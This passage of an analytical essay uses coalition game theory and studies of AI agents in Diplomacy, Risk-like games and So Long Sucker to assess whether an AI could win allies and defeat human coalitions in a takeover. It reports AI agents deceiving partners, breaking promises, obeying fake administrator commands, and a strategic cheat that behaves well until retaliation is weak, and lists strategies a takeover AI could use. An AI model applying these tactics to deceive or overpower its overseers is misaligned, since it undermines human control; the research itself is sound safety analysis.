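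Greater ability would help the AI in this game mainly by raising what it can secure alone. If it improved until the lowest share B and C could hold it to was 0.6, its share would lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and its Shapley value would be 0.7. If that minimum rose to 0.9, the game would become inessential and diplomacy would stop mattering. If Karnofsky is right that AIs could defeat the rest of the world combined, the real contest is close to that point. Hoel's lone conqueror has a guaranteed value near zero, but that tells us little about how it would do with an ally.

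Alliances can survive even when the core is empty. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) models players who meet repeatedly and deter groups from breaking away by promising future rewards and threatening punishment. Suppose the alliance of B and C gives each of them 0.35 a year. The AI offers B 0.65 for a single year, the most it can give, and if B accepts, the others leave B with only 0.05 in every later year. B should refuse as long as it values each year at least half as much as the year before. This protection works only if there are later years. In a contest that one side expects to settle everything, future rewards and punishments can't deter a partner from defecting.

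### What coordination adds

The characteristic function assumes that allies can act as a single player. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a weaker kind of coalition, whose members want the same result but make their random choices independently. They proved that the most such a team can guarantee itself is a unique value, and that no equilibrium of the game gives the team more, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) recounts.

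*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that cannot communicate, teams that can talk only before the game, and teams that can also talk during it. In a simplified version of the paper's examples, an attacker secretly picks one of two gates, and two guards stop the attack only if both stand at that gate. If each guard tosses a coin, they succeed 25% of the time. If they agree beforehand to follow the same coin toss, they succeed 50% of the time. If a lookout can see the attacker and phone both guards, they always succeed. With ten gates and three guards, the chances are 0.1%, 10% and 100%.

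Celli and Gatti proved that gaps like these can grow without limit as games get larger. They then generated random three-player games to see how large the gaps usually are. In games with 2,048 possible endings, talking during play could in theory multiply a team's result by more than 45 compared with only planning beforehand, but on average it multiplied the result by less than 2. The gap was wider in games with more hidden information. It vanishes in games where everyone sees every move, because each teammate can work out the best joint plan independently.

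Those teams at least share a goal. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that players who each look after themselves can settle into a Nash equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse for them than what a team could guarantee without communicating. Rival governments facing the same AI might resemble these players more than they resemble the guards.

In poker, two players who secretly show each other their hands amount to one player with two hands, as *Team Belief DAG* (2022) explains. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) examines colluders who agree on tactics beforehand and share their winnings, but cannot talk during the hand. They can still signal, for instance by agreeing in advance that a certain bet means a certain card.

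Farina and colleagues used two miniature forms of three-player poker. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a tiny deck and there is one round of betting. Leduc hold'em adds a shared card and a second round. The table shows the team's average winnings per hand in four of the seven games they tested, according to whether the lone opponent acts first, second or third. The last column averages the results for those three positions.

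| Game | Opponent first | Opponent second | Opponent third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.041 | 0.026 | −0.045 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn, 7 cards | 0.059 | 0.029 | −0.026 | 0.021 |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.197 |
| Leduc, 12 cards | 0.199 | 0.142 | −0.022 | 0.106 |

Three equal players who took turns in each seat would all break even, so the average is roughly how much a player loses by facing a team. That loss is modest, since the most one player can lose in a hand is 2 chips in these Kuhn games and 7 in Leduc. Across all seven games, the lone player profited in 5 of the 21 combinations of game and seat, always when acting third, after seeing what both opponents did. A good enough position can therefore outweigh an alliance, just as an extra queen outweighed Stockfish's skill.

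Finding the best joint plan is hard. Farina and colleagues' program needed about 24 minutes to solve seven-card Kuhn poker to within half a percent of the range of payoffs, and more than a day for nine-card Leduc. Their later algorithm, in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020), ran about a thousand times faster than the previous best on games that both could solve. If joint planning is this demanding, AIs may have an advantage over people as coalition members as well as on their own.

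### Programs that learn to collude

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, trained poker programs to collude by having each one maximise its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. The training used the same family of regret calculations as Pluribus. The game was three-player hold'em with two betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. The colluders never saw each other's cards and could cooperate only through their bets. One way to help a partner is to raise whenever the partner raises, which makes it expensive for the third player to stay in.

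The colluders gained an average of 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a program that did not collude. In a different form of hold'em, Pluribus beat professionals by 48 thousandths per hand. Colluding without communicating therefore gained players about as much per hand as Pluribus gained from superhuman skill.

Mazrooei and colleagues then created seven strong programs and seven weak ones, which had learned from a much cruder simplification of the game, and had every possible trio play a million hands. On average, an ordinary strong program won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand and an ordinary weak one lost 15. Strong colluders won about 36 and weak colluders lost about 12, so colluding reduced the weak pair's losses but didn't make up for their lack of skill.

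These averages understate the value of colluding, because each colluder met its partner in only 12 of its 78 line-ups. They also combine results against all opponents, so they do not show how two weak colluders fared against one strong player, the match most relevant to claim B. They do show that unnecessary caution reduced winnings. A strong program that always played as if the other two were colluding won only 20, while one that took precautions only when colluders were present won 32.

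Mazrooei and colleagues ran the experiment to catch colluders. They estimated how much each action changed every player's expected winnings, then looked for pairs who kept helping each other. Both pairs of colluders ranked among the four most suspicious of the 91 possible pairs, even though one pair was losing money. Some programs that helped a neighbour by accident looked just as suspicious. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) instead looks for collusion by measuring how much one player's actions reveal about another's.

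Methods like these might expose AIs that collude in financial markets, where many transactions are available to study. But even Mazrooei and colleagues' reduced test used 100,000 hands for each trio, far more evidence than anyone would have before a single attempt at takeover.

### When one player can beat two

Poker mixes skill with luck, and no program plays it perfectly. In *Three-player impartial games*, Propp (1998) removed both complications and asked when one player can force a win against two others working together. The main example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever moves last wins. With two players, one of them can always force a win.

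With three players, one player can still force a win from some positions. If the heaps contain 1, 1 and 2 counters, the first player takes one counter from the largest heap. Three single counters remain, so the other two players must each take one, even if they are working together, and the first player wins by taking the last.

If the heaps contain 1 and 2 counters, though, nobody can force a win. If the first player removes either heap, the second player removes the other and wins. If the first player takes one counter from the larger heap, the third player wins. The first player is a kingmaker, unable to win but able to choose the winner.

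When at least two heaps contain two or more counters, any two players can cooperate to defeat the third. If these are the only two heaps, the pair avoid emptying either one until the third player has moved, and then take whatever is left. Propp proved that the third player still loses if the players add another game of this type and choose on each turn which game to move in. According to Propp, any two players can defeat the third in most positions.

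A player who can beat two opponents combined in each of two games may lose that ability when the games are played together. With only two players, someone who moves second and can win each game can also win the pair, by always replying in the game where the opponent has just moved. Propp proved that with three players, someone who moves second and can beat the other two combined in each game alone can never do so when the games are played together.

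Greater intelligence would not help the lone player in these positions, because the analysis already assumes that every player plays perfectly. This counts against the most general form of claim B, that a sufficiently capable agent beats any united opposition. It is weaker evidence about people, who play imperfectly and might lose to a cleverer opponent from positions that a perfect pair would win. The pair also needs a reason to cooperate, since only one of them can make the last move. As Propp notes, a partner must trust the winner to share the prize, and the third player can always offer a bigger share.

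### Copying the stronger player

In a contest over resources, a majority might do well without defeating the AI. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), considers a world in which an AI with alien goals controls 1% of all resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humans with 99% of the total.

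Christiano calls the premise behind this the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would win about as much influence. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it.

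Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* covers games in which the players' shares always add up to one and the rules treat every player alike. Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows everyone else's strategy, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. For *k* = 100, the coalition divides into 99 groups the size of the minority, and each group independently copies the minority's strategy. Since the rules treat all players alike, the minority can expect no more than any of the groups.

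Each of the 99 groups needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has, and the groups do not have to coordinate with each other. So the result could hold even if claim C is right and humans never unite, as long as no group joins the other side.

Taylor's other theorem explains why a minority has no similar protection. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who chose the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, and each outsider has a one in a hundred chance of guessing it. Together, the outsiders can expect at most 1% of the prize.

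But a majority cannot always secure even its proportional share. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half. A majority can even lose outright. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar, which the others share. If two allies choose different colours, the other three lose money even if they can see what the pair has chosen. Together they lose three dollars if they all pick the same colour, and fifty cents if they split two and one.

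The theorem also leaves out much of what makes an AI dangerous. Its players all have the same options, whereas humans might not be able to copy a strategy that depends on superhuman planning. Taylor adds that real strategies depend on circumstances, such as where you are, so it is often unclear what copying one would mean. If the AI's strategy is to destroy its opponents in a first strike, they may not survive to copy it.

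Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers unsolved alignment the most important. If people cannot build capable AI that shares their goals, they cannot copy a plan to build one. Other failures come from having many players. AIs with different goals might compromise more easily than humans do, and could combine into one efficient bloc while 99 human groups stayed separate. An AI that controls 1% of resources could also threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, a threat that people who want to live in that world can't credibly make in return. Christiano still considers the assumption a useful approximation, partly because a majority can often stop a minority without copying it.

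The post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show how such a threat works. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

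B would press the button, because pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, and an even chance of winning is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance and knows that passing is worth only 60% of 2, or 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same button and A gets to use it first, but B wins everything because A has more to lose from a disaster. Taylor's theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only games in which the players' shares always add up to one.

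## Games in which players negotiate and betray

Player B wins that game without speaking, because A can see the button and work out the rest, but most alliances require communication. Before two rivals can unite against an AI, one of them has to suggest it, and each has to believe that the other will go through with it. Negotiation in Diplomacy and similar games is what economists call cheap talk, because players can promise anything and no rule makes them keep their word.

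### What words can do without enforcement

Talk is enough when players only need to agree on a plan. In the game where three players secretly write down each other's names, any two can win by naming each other, but nobody knows in advance which two. A single message, "name me and I'll name you", settles it. The promise needs no enforcement, because if you expect your partner to write your name, you can't do better than to write theirs.

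A promise is harder to believe when the person making it would gain by breaking it. Suppose two neighbours in Diplomacy agree to leave their border unguarded and send their armies elsewhere. In this invented example, each gains two supply centres if both keep the agreement. If only one keeps it, the attacker gains three and the other loses one. If both attack, neither gains anything. A player who plans to attack has as much reason to promise peace as one who doesn't, so you can't tell from the promise which they will do. As in other repeated alliances, the threat of later punishment can keep the peace until the last turn, when both should attack.

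An outsider can also break an alliance by telling one partner that the other is about to attack, even if the outsider has no better offer to make. The warning may work just as well if it is false.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of talk go with success. The researchers used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as apologising, reassuring, paying compliments and discussing specific moves. Players who used any of the eight in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20).

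A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Success may also cause some of the talk, since a player who is doing well has more to offer. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing players with the same number of centres. Eventual winners still used the tactics more often than losers.

### Promises that bind and promises that don't

Measuring the value of enforcement requires games that differ only in whether players can break their word. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) set up such games by taking existing Diplomacy programs that played without communicating and letting pairs of them sign contracts for the next turn. A peace contract forbids the two players from attacking each other, while a full contract fixes all of their orders.

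The programs do not write sentences. They simulate how the game might go under various contracts and look for a deal that maximises

(your gain over no deal) × (your partner's gain over no deal),

a rule that John Nash proposed for bargaining. If one contract would raise the two players' chances of winning by 10 and 2 percentage points, and another would raise them by 6 and 5, the rule favours 6 and 5, because 30 is more than 20.

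When contracts were binding, programs that could sign full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that could not negotiate. Programs that could sign peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. All the programs chose their moves using the same trained networks, so the advantage came from the agreements.

Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break contracts. The more sophisticated contract-breaking program signed a contract and chose whichever move looked best, assuming its partner would honour the contract. It won two to three times as often as programs that kept their contracts.

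They tried two defences. One kind of program refused all further deals with anyone who had broken a contract with it. Another kind punished the cheat for the rest of the game, choosing moves to maximise its own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When most of the players were punishers, cheats won less often than punishers did. Each punisher acted only against those who had broken a contract with it, so the victims did not need to agree on a joint response. This counts somewhat against claim C, that humans will not unite in time, because it suggests that separate reactions can sometimes substitute for a formal alliance.

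Finally, Kramár and colleagues tested a more patient cheat, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. They tried many settings for these two thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six punishers. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games. Over all games it won only 1.7% more often than a punisher, so punishment removed almost all the advantage of cheating. But punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues warn that programs that kept learning might stop punishing.

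A player who keeps promises only until nobody can retaliate makes it hard to judge an AI by its record. Suppose you think a partner is equally likely to be this kind of player or to be honest for good. If both kinds would keep their promises for the first eighty turns, then after eighty turns of good behaviour you should still think the two are equally likely.

### From Cicero to general language models

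Meta's Cicero was the first program to reach human level in Diplomacy while negotiating in ordinary English. A planning system chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Later work attributed most of its success to tactics. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), copies of Cicero played each other using different kinds of messages. The most useful kind added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 further games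 with people. It was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, who lied to it more once they recognised it as an AI.

Cicero's makers trained it on tens of thousands of human games that included the players' messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that now lets general language models play the full game without such training. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, and models that people rated highly as chatbots generally did better.

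Duffy and colleagues also used language models to judge whether four of the models kept their promises, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack, compared with 10% to 49% of their promises to stay neutral or not to attack. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, since support orders are easy to get wrong, the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that models gave in the ranking games.

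A player's relations with the other powers usually got worse as its army grew, as we would expect if the others had begun to see it as a threat. This slightly supports doubts about claim C. But o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even with a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspect that this friendliness slowed it down by making it reluctant to attack its allies. When they removed talk from the game, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With talk, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

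Another test put a model in charge of Turkey at a point where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model had one round of messages to improve relations. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the other powers. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved very little, but lies and apologies worked better. Messages containing a fake command from an administrator to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. An AI might therefore recruit other AIs by methods that would be useless on a person, although this one might not work on a more capable model.

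### *Cooperate to Compete*

All the players in those language-model games were AIs. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested similar skills against people. They simplified the board game Risk so that success would depend less on spatial reasoning and more on negotiation.

Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these make up four regions, and the other two are chokepoints. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn a player places new troops and may then attack neighbours, hold one private conversation of up to eight messages, and place up to two troops on another player's territory as support. Dice decide the battles. Players can lie freely, and the only penalty for breaking a promise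 is how the others react.

Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues drew the agents from a pool of six models made by Google, OpenAI and xAI, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with only AI players. The table compares the humans with agents drawn from the pool and with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

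| | Humans | AI pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

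Four equal players would each win 25% of the time. The humans clearly did better than the pool (*p* = 0.006), and their results were not statistically distinguishable from Gemini 3.1 Pro's (*p* = 0.86). But with only 82 games, the human win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the humans could be better or worse than Gemini. When O'Neill and colleagues estimated each player's strength from all the games, the humans were level with the three best models and above the three weaker ones.

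O'Neill and colleagues report two rates for human deals, 73.5% in their introduction and detailed results and 83.5% in their main discussion, so the table includes both. On either figure, humans walked away from negotiations more often than the AIs did.

The abstract calls humans "significantly less reliable partners" than AI agents, but only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0006). Humans also kept a smaller share of their agreements than the pool did, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). The AIs were not especially honest either. Judging by their private reasoning, agents from the pool deceived their partners in 20% of negotiations and Gemini in 31%. There is no equivalent figure for the humans, because their private reasoning was not available.

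The figures for support matter most for claim D, that an AI can win allies. Humans, whose partners were all AIs, received more than five times as many promises of support as they gave. The AIs easily got people to agree to something, but rarely got them to promise troops. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the most support and still won about as often as the humans, so a player could be generous in this game and still win.

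O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's instructions or options and measured how often it won against other AIs, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to make more ambitious demands | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
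| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

An agent that could not negotiate won only slightly more than half as often. The other three players could still talk to each other, so this result shows the harm of being left out of the conversation, but not what would happen if everyone were silent. Keeping to one partner also seemed to hurt, but that difference is not statistically significant. The remaining changes all helped. None of the five *p*-values is below 0.01, the threshold under the strictest correction for five comparisons. The harm from silence is still easy to believe, because Kramár and colleagues found a large advantage for negotiators in a different game.

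When instructed to deceive, the agent misled its partner in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%. It still kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%, so most of the extra deception didn't involve breaking them. An agent can, for example, mislead a partner by hiding its goal while doing exactly what it promised that turn, and a coalition that watches only for broken promises would miss this.

### So Long Sucker

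*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a much less formal experiment published online in early 2026, had a very different result. It used So Long Sucker, a game that Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, which they can capture. They can also give each other chips, and a player who runs out and gets no help drops out. The last player left wins, so the winner eventually has to turn on any allies.

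The experiment began with 146 games among AIs. In the longest version of the game, Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the time. It repeatedly offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank" and later announced that the bank had closed. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the bank never appeared. The copies mostly took turns in a fixed rotation and each seat won about a quarter of the games.

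Members of the public then played individually against three AIs. The humans won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally skilled.

Most of the six models were small or fast, and none was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the month before. Kimi K2 held one or more seats in at least 528 of the 605 games. The report mentions players leaving because "the AI gets stuck", and one player found that Kimi K2 repeatedly made mistakes about who held which chips and announced eliminations that had not happened.

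Only about one session in ten produced a finished game. According to the report, people were not quitting because they were losing, since the human had been eliminated in just 0.7% of the games abandoned after the player had taken at least one turn, but players can be losing long before they are eliminated. In 98% of those games nobody had been eliminated yet, so we can't tell who would have won. There were 2,900 of these games, and if the humans had gone on to win only a quarter of them, their overall win rate would have been 36%. A quarter is probably too low, given how well people did in the games they finished, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on unfinished games.

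The AIs mostly attacked each other. When an AI captured a pile, the victim was another AI 86% of the time. An AI choosing at random among three opponents would hit another AI 67% of the time, and less often once some AIs had dropped out. The AIs had noticed the human, whom they mentioned in 92% of their private reasoning, but they did little to stop the human from winning.

This is claim C with the roles reversed. Three AIs could talk freely but failed to unite against a human who was beating them nearly every time. The result would be stronger evidence about people if the AIs had played competently, because players who lose track of the chips may also fail to notice who is winning.

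The game also tests an assumption in Karnofsky's argument, that AIs will coordinate against humans. Humans won 93% of 207 games against three copies of Kimi K2, so being copies of the same model did not make the AIs coordinate against them. But each copy was trying to win for itself, whereas Karnofsky has in mind AIs that share a goal. The report also concludes that mixed teams of models are harder to beat, but the lowest human win rate it gives, 60%, comes from only five games.

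### Why humans did better in one game than in the other

The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to be sure what caused the gap between 41.5% and 88.4%, but the choice of models probably explains much of it. In *Cooperate to Compete*, humans were stronger than the three weaker models and only level with the best three, none of which played So Long Sucker.

An agent's ability to follow the game probably matters too. O'Neill and colleagues kept their map small and gave each agent a written account of the visible board and past turns, so the agents could at least negotiate about the real situation. If Kimi K2 believed that players had been eliminated when they hadn't, its alliances would have made little sense, however persuasive its messages.

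The rules of So Long Sucker also favour a good player more than those of *Cooperate to Compete* do. *Cooperate to Compete* is a race with dice and secret goals, so someone who plays well can still lose to a lucky rival whose goal they never guessed. So Long Sucker has no dice, and a player makes progress just by surviving while the others eliminate each other, so a patient human can benefit when AIs fight among themselves.

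Finally, the Berkeley players were recruited, while the So Long Sucker players were people who found the website and finished the game. To separate these explanations, researchers could have Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 play So Long Sucker against recruited players who finish every game. Both experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, and later models may well do better at either game.

### Bargaining with trained negotiators

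The humans in both experiments were mostly amateurs at the game. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead tested GPT-5 against students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. It cites earlier research that found such students negotiate about as well as professionals.

In one exercise, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Zhu and colleagues measured how the two sides divided the gain from making a deal. If a seller would accept anything above $500,000 and a buyer would pay up to $600,000, for example, a price of $540,000 gives the seller 40% of the gain and the buyer 60%. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% on average. It beat the students whether or not it had extra software to help it plan and keep track of the negotiation.

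In the other exercise, the two sides negotiated a job offer with several terms, so each could give way on whatever mattered less to it. The students had just received coaching in this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the extra software. The students took 53.8% of the gain and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in 40 sessions (*p* = 0.27).

So GPT-5 negotiated at least as well as trained people when there were only two parties. But *PieArena* leaves out what makes alliances difficult. Deals were binding once accepted, so neither side could betray the other afterwards, and no third party could make a better offer.

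Lying also helped less there. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, in negotiations between AIs, a model that always lied would get only about three percentage points more of the gain than a model that never did. In *Cooperate to Compete*, instructing an agent to deceive raised its win rate by about ten points. The two figures measure different things, but lying could plausibly help more among four players, because a player can tell each rival something different and the rivals may not compare what they were told.

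### Allies for the AI and allies against it

An AI trying to take over needs allies who will take risks for it as well as make agreements with it. The native peoples who joined Cortés supplied most of his army and took most of the risk. Nobody in these experiments did anything comparable for an AI. People readily made deals with AI players, but in *Cooperate to Compete* they seldom committed troops to them, even though losing troops in a game does a person no real harm. The present evidence supports claim D better for agreements than for sacrifices.

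That reluctance may not be much protection. Agents in the same game won more often after they were told, in a few sentences, to ask for support or make more ambitious demands, so their usual generosity seems to be partly a habit. O'Neill and colleagues point out that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which conflicts with playing to win. An AI trying to seize power would have no reason to be generous unless it benefited.

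AI allies may be easier to recruit. In these games, AIs reached a deal in nearly all their negotiations with each other, gained by deceiving each other, and sometimes obeyed a fake command. Some of this may be because the models were weak. When people tried similar commands on their AI opponents in 12 games of So Long Sucker, none of the models complied.

To test claim C, we would want several people to face an AI they recognised, with time to discuss what to do about it. Cicero's later games with people came closest to this. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, the players could reliably tell which messages came from a machine, and they were free to warn each other. They became less honest with Cicero, but it still won nearly every game, even against top players. This gives some support to claim C. But each player was trying to win, and the rules of Diplomacy give a losing player no reason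 to prefer a human winner to an AI.

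## What players want, and the power of those who cannot win

A Diplomacy player who can no longer win still has armies, and no rule gives that player a reason to prefer one winner to another. In *Characteristics of Games*, Elias, Garfield and Gutschera (2012) reduce this problem to a game they call the chip-taking game. Each player starts with ten chips and, on their turn, removes one chip from any player. The last player with chips wins.

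Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo play in that order, each has one chip left, and it is Ana's turn. If she removes Ben's chip, Cleo moves next, removes Ana's and wins. If she removes Cleo's chip, Ben wins the same way. Ana is a kingmaker, like the first player in Propp's game with heaps of 1 and 2 counters. Even if Ben has played far better than Cleo, that helps him now only if it makes Ana want to choose him. She may care more about which of them took more of her chips.

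*Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes a real game in which Turkey betrayed the writer, who was playing Italy. The writer then invited Germany, Turkey's biggest rival, to take over Italian territory, and used Italy's remaining units to support German attacks. Austria joined in, and Turkey fell from near the top to a distant third. The writer admits he acted mostly out of anger, but he often played with the same people and also wanted them to be wary of betraying him in later games.

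Some readers disliked this. One, who had played a few dozen games in college, wrote that nobody there took revenge for reasons outside the game, because it seemed wrong. Another argued that groups with different conventions are playing different games under the same name. The Pluribus and Diplodocus experiments used anonymous players, which left little room for grudges or reputations to carry over from elsewhere, whereas governments know who betrayed them last time.

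Motives from outside the game can also hold an alliance together. During the game in which Turkey betrayed him, the writer asked a religious friend who was playing India to swear before God not to attack. He trusted the oath enough to leave their shared border undefended. In a game the writer moderated, five visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, allied against the two players who were not fellows and eliminated both. Their organiser wanted to prove that people from the institute were good at cooperating.

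The essay also offers a less flattering explanation. Any five of the seven players could have ganged up on the other two, so everyone risked being one of the two. The players could tell which five it would be from an obvious difference between them. The division between humans and the AI is equally obvious, provided that people can tell who is on which side.

### Why visible strength attracts attack

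Elias and colleagues also describe a version of the chip-taking game that includes chess. On your turn, you choose an opponent and play chess against them. Your opponent loses two chips if you win and one if you don't. Elias and colleagues argue that former world champion Garry Kasparov would do no better than anyone else, and probably worse, because the other players would keep choosing him until he was out.

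Politics cancels out skill only if the other players notice the skill and act on it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one of three players, the champion, wins every game of chess. If both rivals always target the champion, the champion loses two chips a round and is eliminated well before removing their combined 20. But if the rivals choose their targets by tossing a coin, the champion loses about one chip a round while they lose about three and a half between them, and the champion will usually win. Similarly, in a three-way duel, the best shot may be the most likely to die if both of the others aim at that person first.

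The strategies the book predicts for such games include lying low, waiting while others fight, and offering benefits outside the game. An AI attempting a takeover could use all three.

Elias and colleagues argue that all games in which players can freely choose whom to harm are in some sense the same game. *The Characteristics of Games (Part III.)* (2016), a blog post that quotes the chapter at length, concludes that skill at the mechanics of Diplomacy may not help you much, because people will gang up on you once they notice it. The AI results suggest that this is overstated. Diplodocus and Cicero both did well against people, even though Cicero's later opponents knew which player was the machine.

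Designers often treat this kind of politics as a fault to be fixed. Richard Garfield, who co-wrote the book, built the card game Vampire: The Eternal Struggle around a rule that you attack the player on your left. In *If Magic is a hand of poker*, an interview by the game's publisher, Black Chantry, he explains that the rule keeps the choice of whom to attack from dominating play. In *Richard Garfield’s Designer Diary for King of Tokyo Duel* (2025), he says he deliberately gave players little control over whom they damaged in the original King of Tokyo, a dice game for larger groups.

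Poker has a similar limit. As the blog post points out, honest players can't aim their bets at one particular opponent, so poker almost never becomes political. This helps explain why Pluribus's skill showed so clearly. Governments can choose whom to sanction, arm or attack, so a state or an AI that looks too strong faces more danger from the others than Pluribus did.

### How the prize changes an alliance

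The value of stopping a leader also depends on how the game rewards everyone else. In a Diplomacy position where France has 17 supply centres, Turkey 10 and Italy 7, France wins everything if it captures one more. If Turkey and Italy stop it, the game is a draw, and the players' scores depend on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | France | Turkey | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an outright win counts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
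| Survivors share a draw equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Shares follow the square of centres held | 66% | 23% | 11% |

If only a win counts and Italy has no chance of one, it gains nothing by stopping France.

If the survivors share a draw equally, Italy has a strong reason to help Turkey stop France from winning. But France and Turkey would each get half if they eliminated Italy before the draw. Italy can threaten to give France the last centre if Turkey attacks, and Turkey would then lose its third of the prize. A kingmaker can therefore use its power to survive, as well as to take revenge.

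The third rule makes Italy a less reliable ally. Taking a centre from its enemy, France, would raise Italy's share from 11.2% to 15.2%, but taking one from its ally, Turkey, would raise it almost as much, to 14.7%. Researchers used this rule to score the no-press programs in the earlier experiments, and those programs might have formed firmer alliances under equal shares.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, point out that both ways of scoring a draw still divide a fixed prize. They also consider ending the game after a set number of turns and scoring each player by, for example, the square root of their number of centres. A player with four centres would gain 0.24 points by capturing a fifth and lose 0.27 by dropping to three, so a fight with even odds would not be worth the risk. But they suspect players would take the unclaimed centres and then sit still, which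 requires little cooperation.

### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues therefore designed a game that rewards disarmament. Each winter, a power earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Nobody wins or loses, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible before the game ends after a fixed number of years. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. If it disbands all five units, it earns five points, but its neighbours can then take its centres unopposed.

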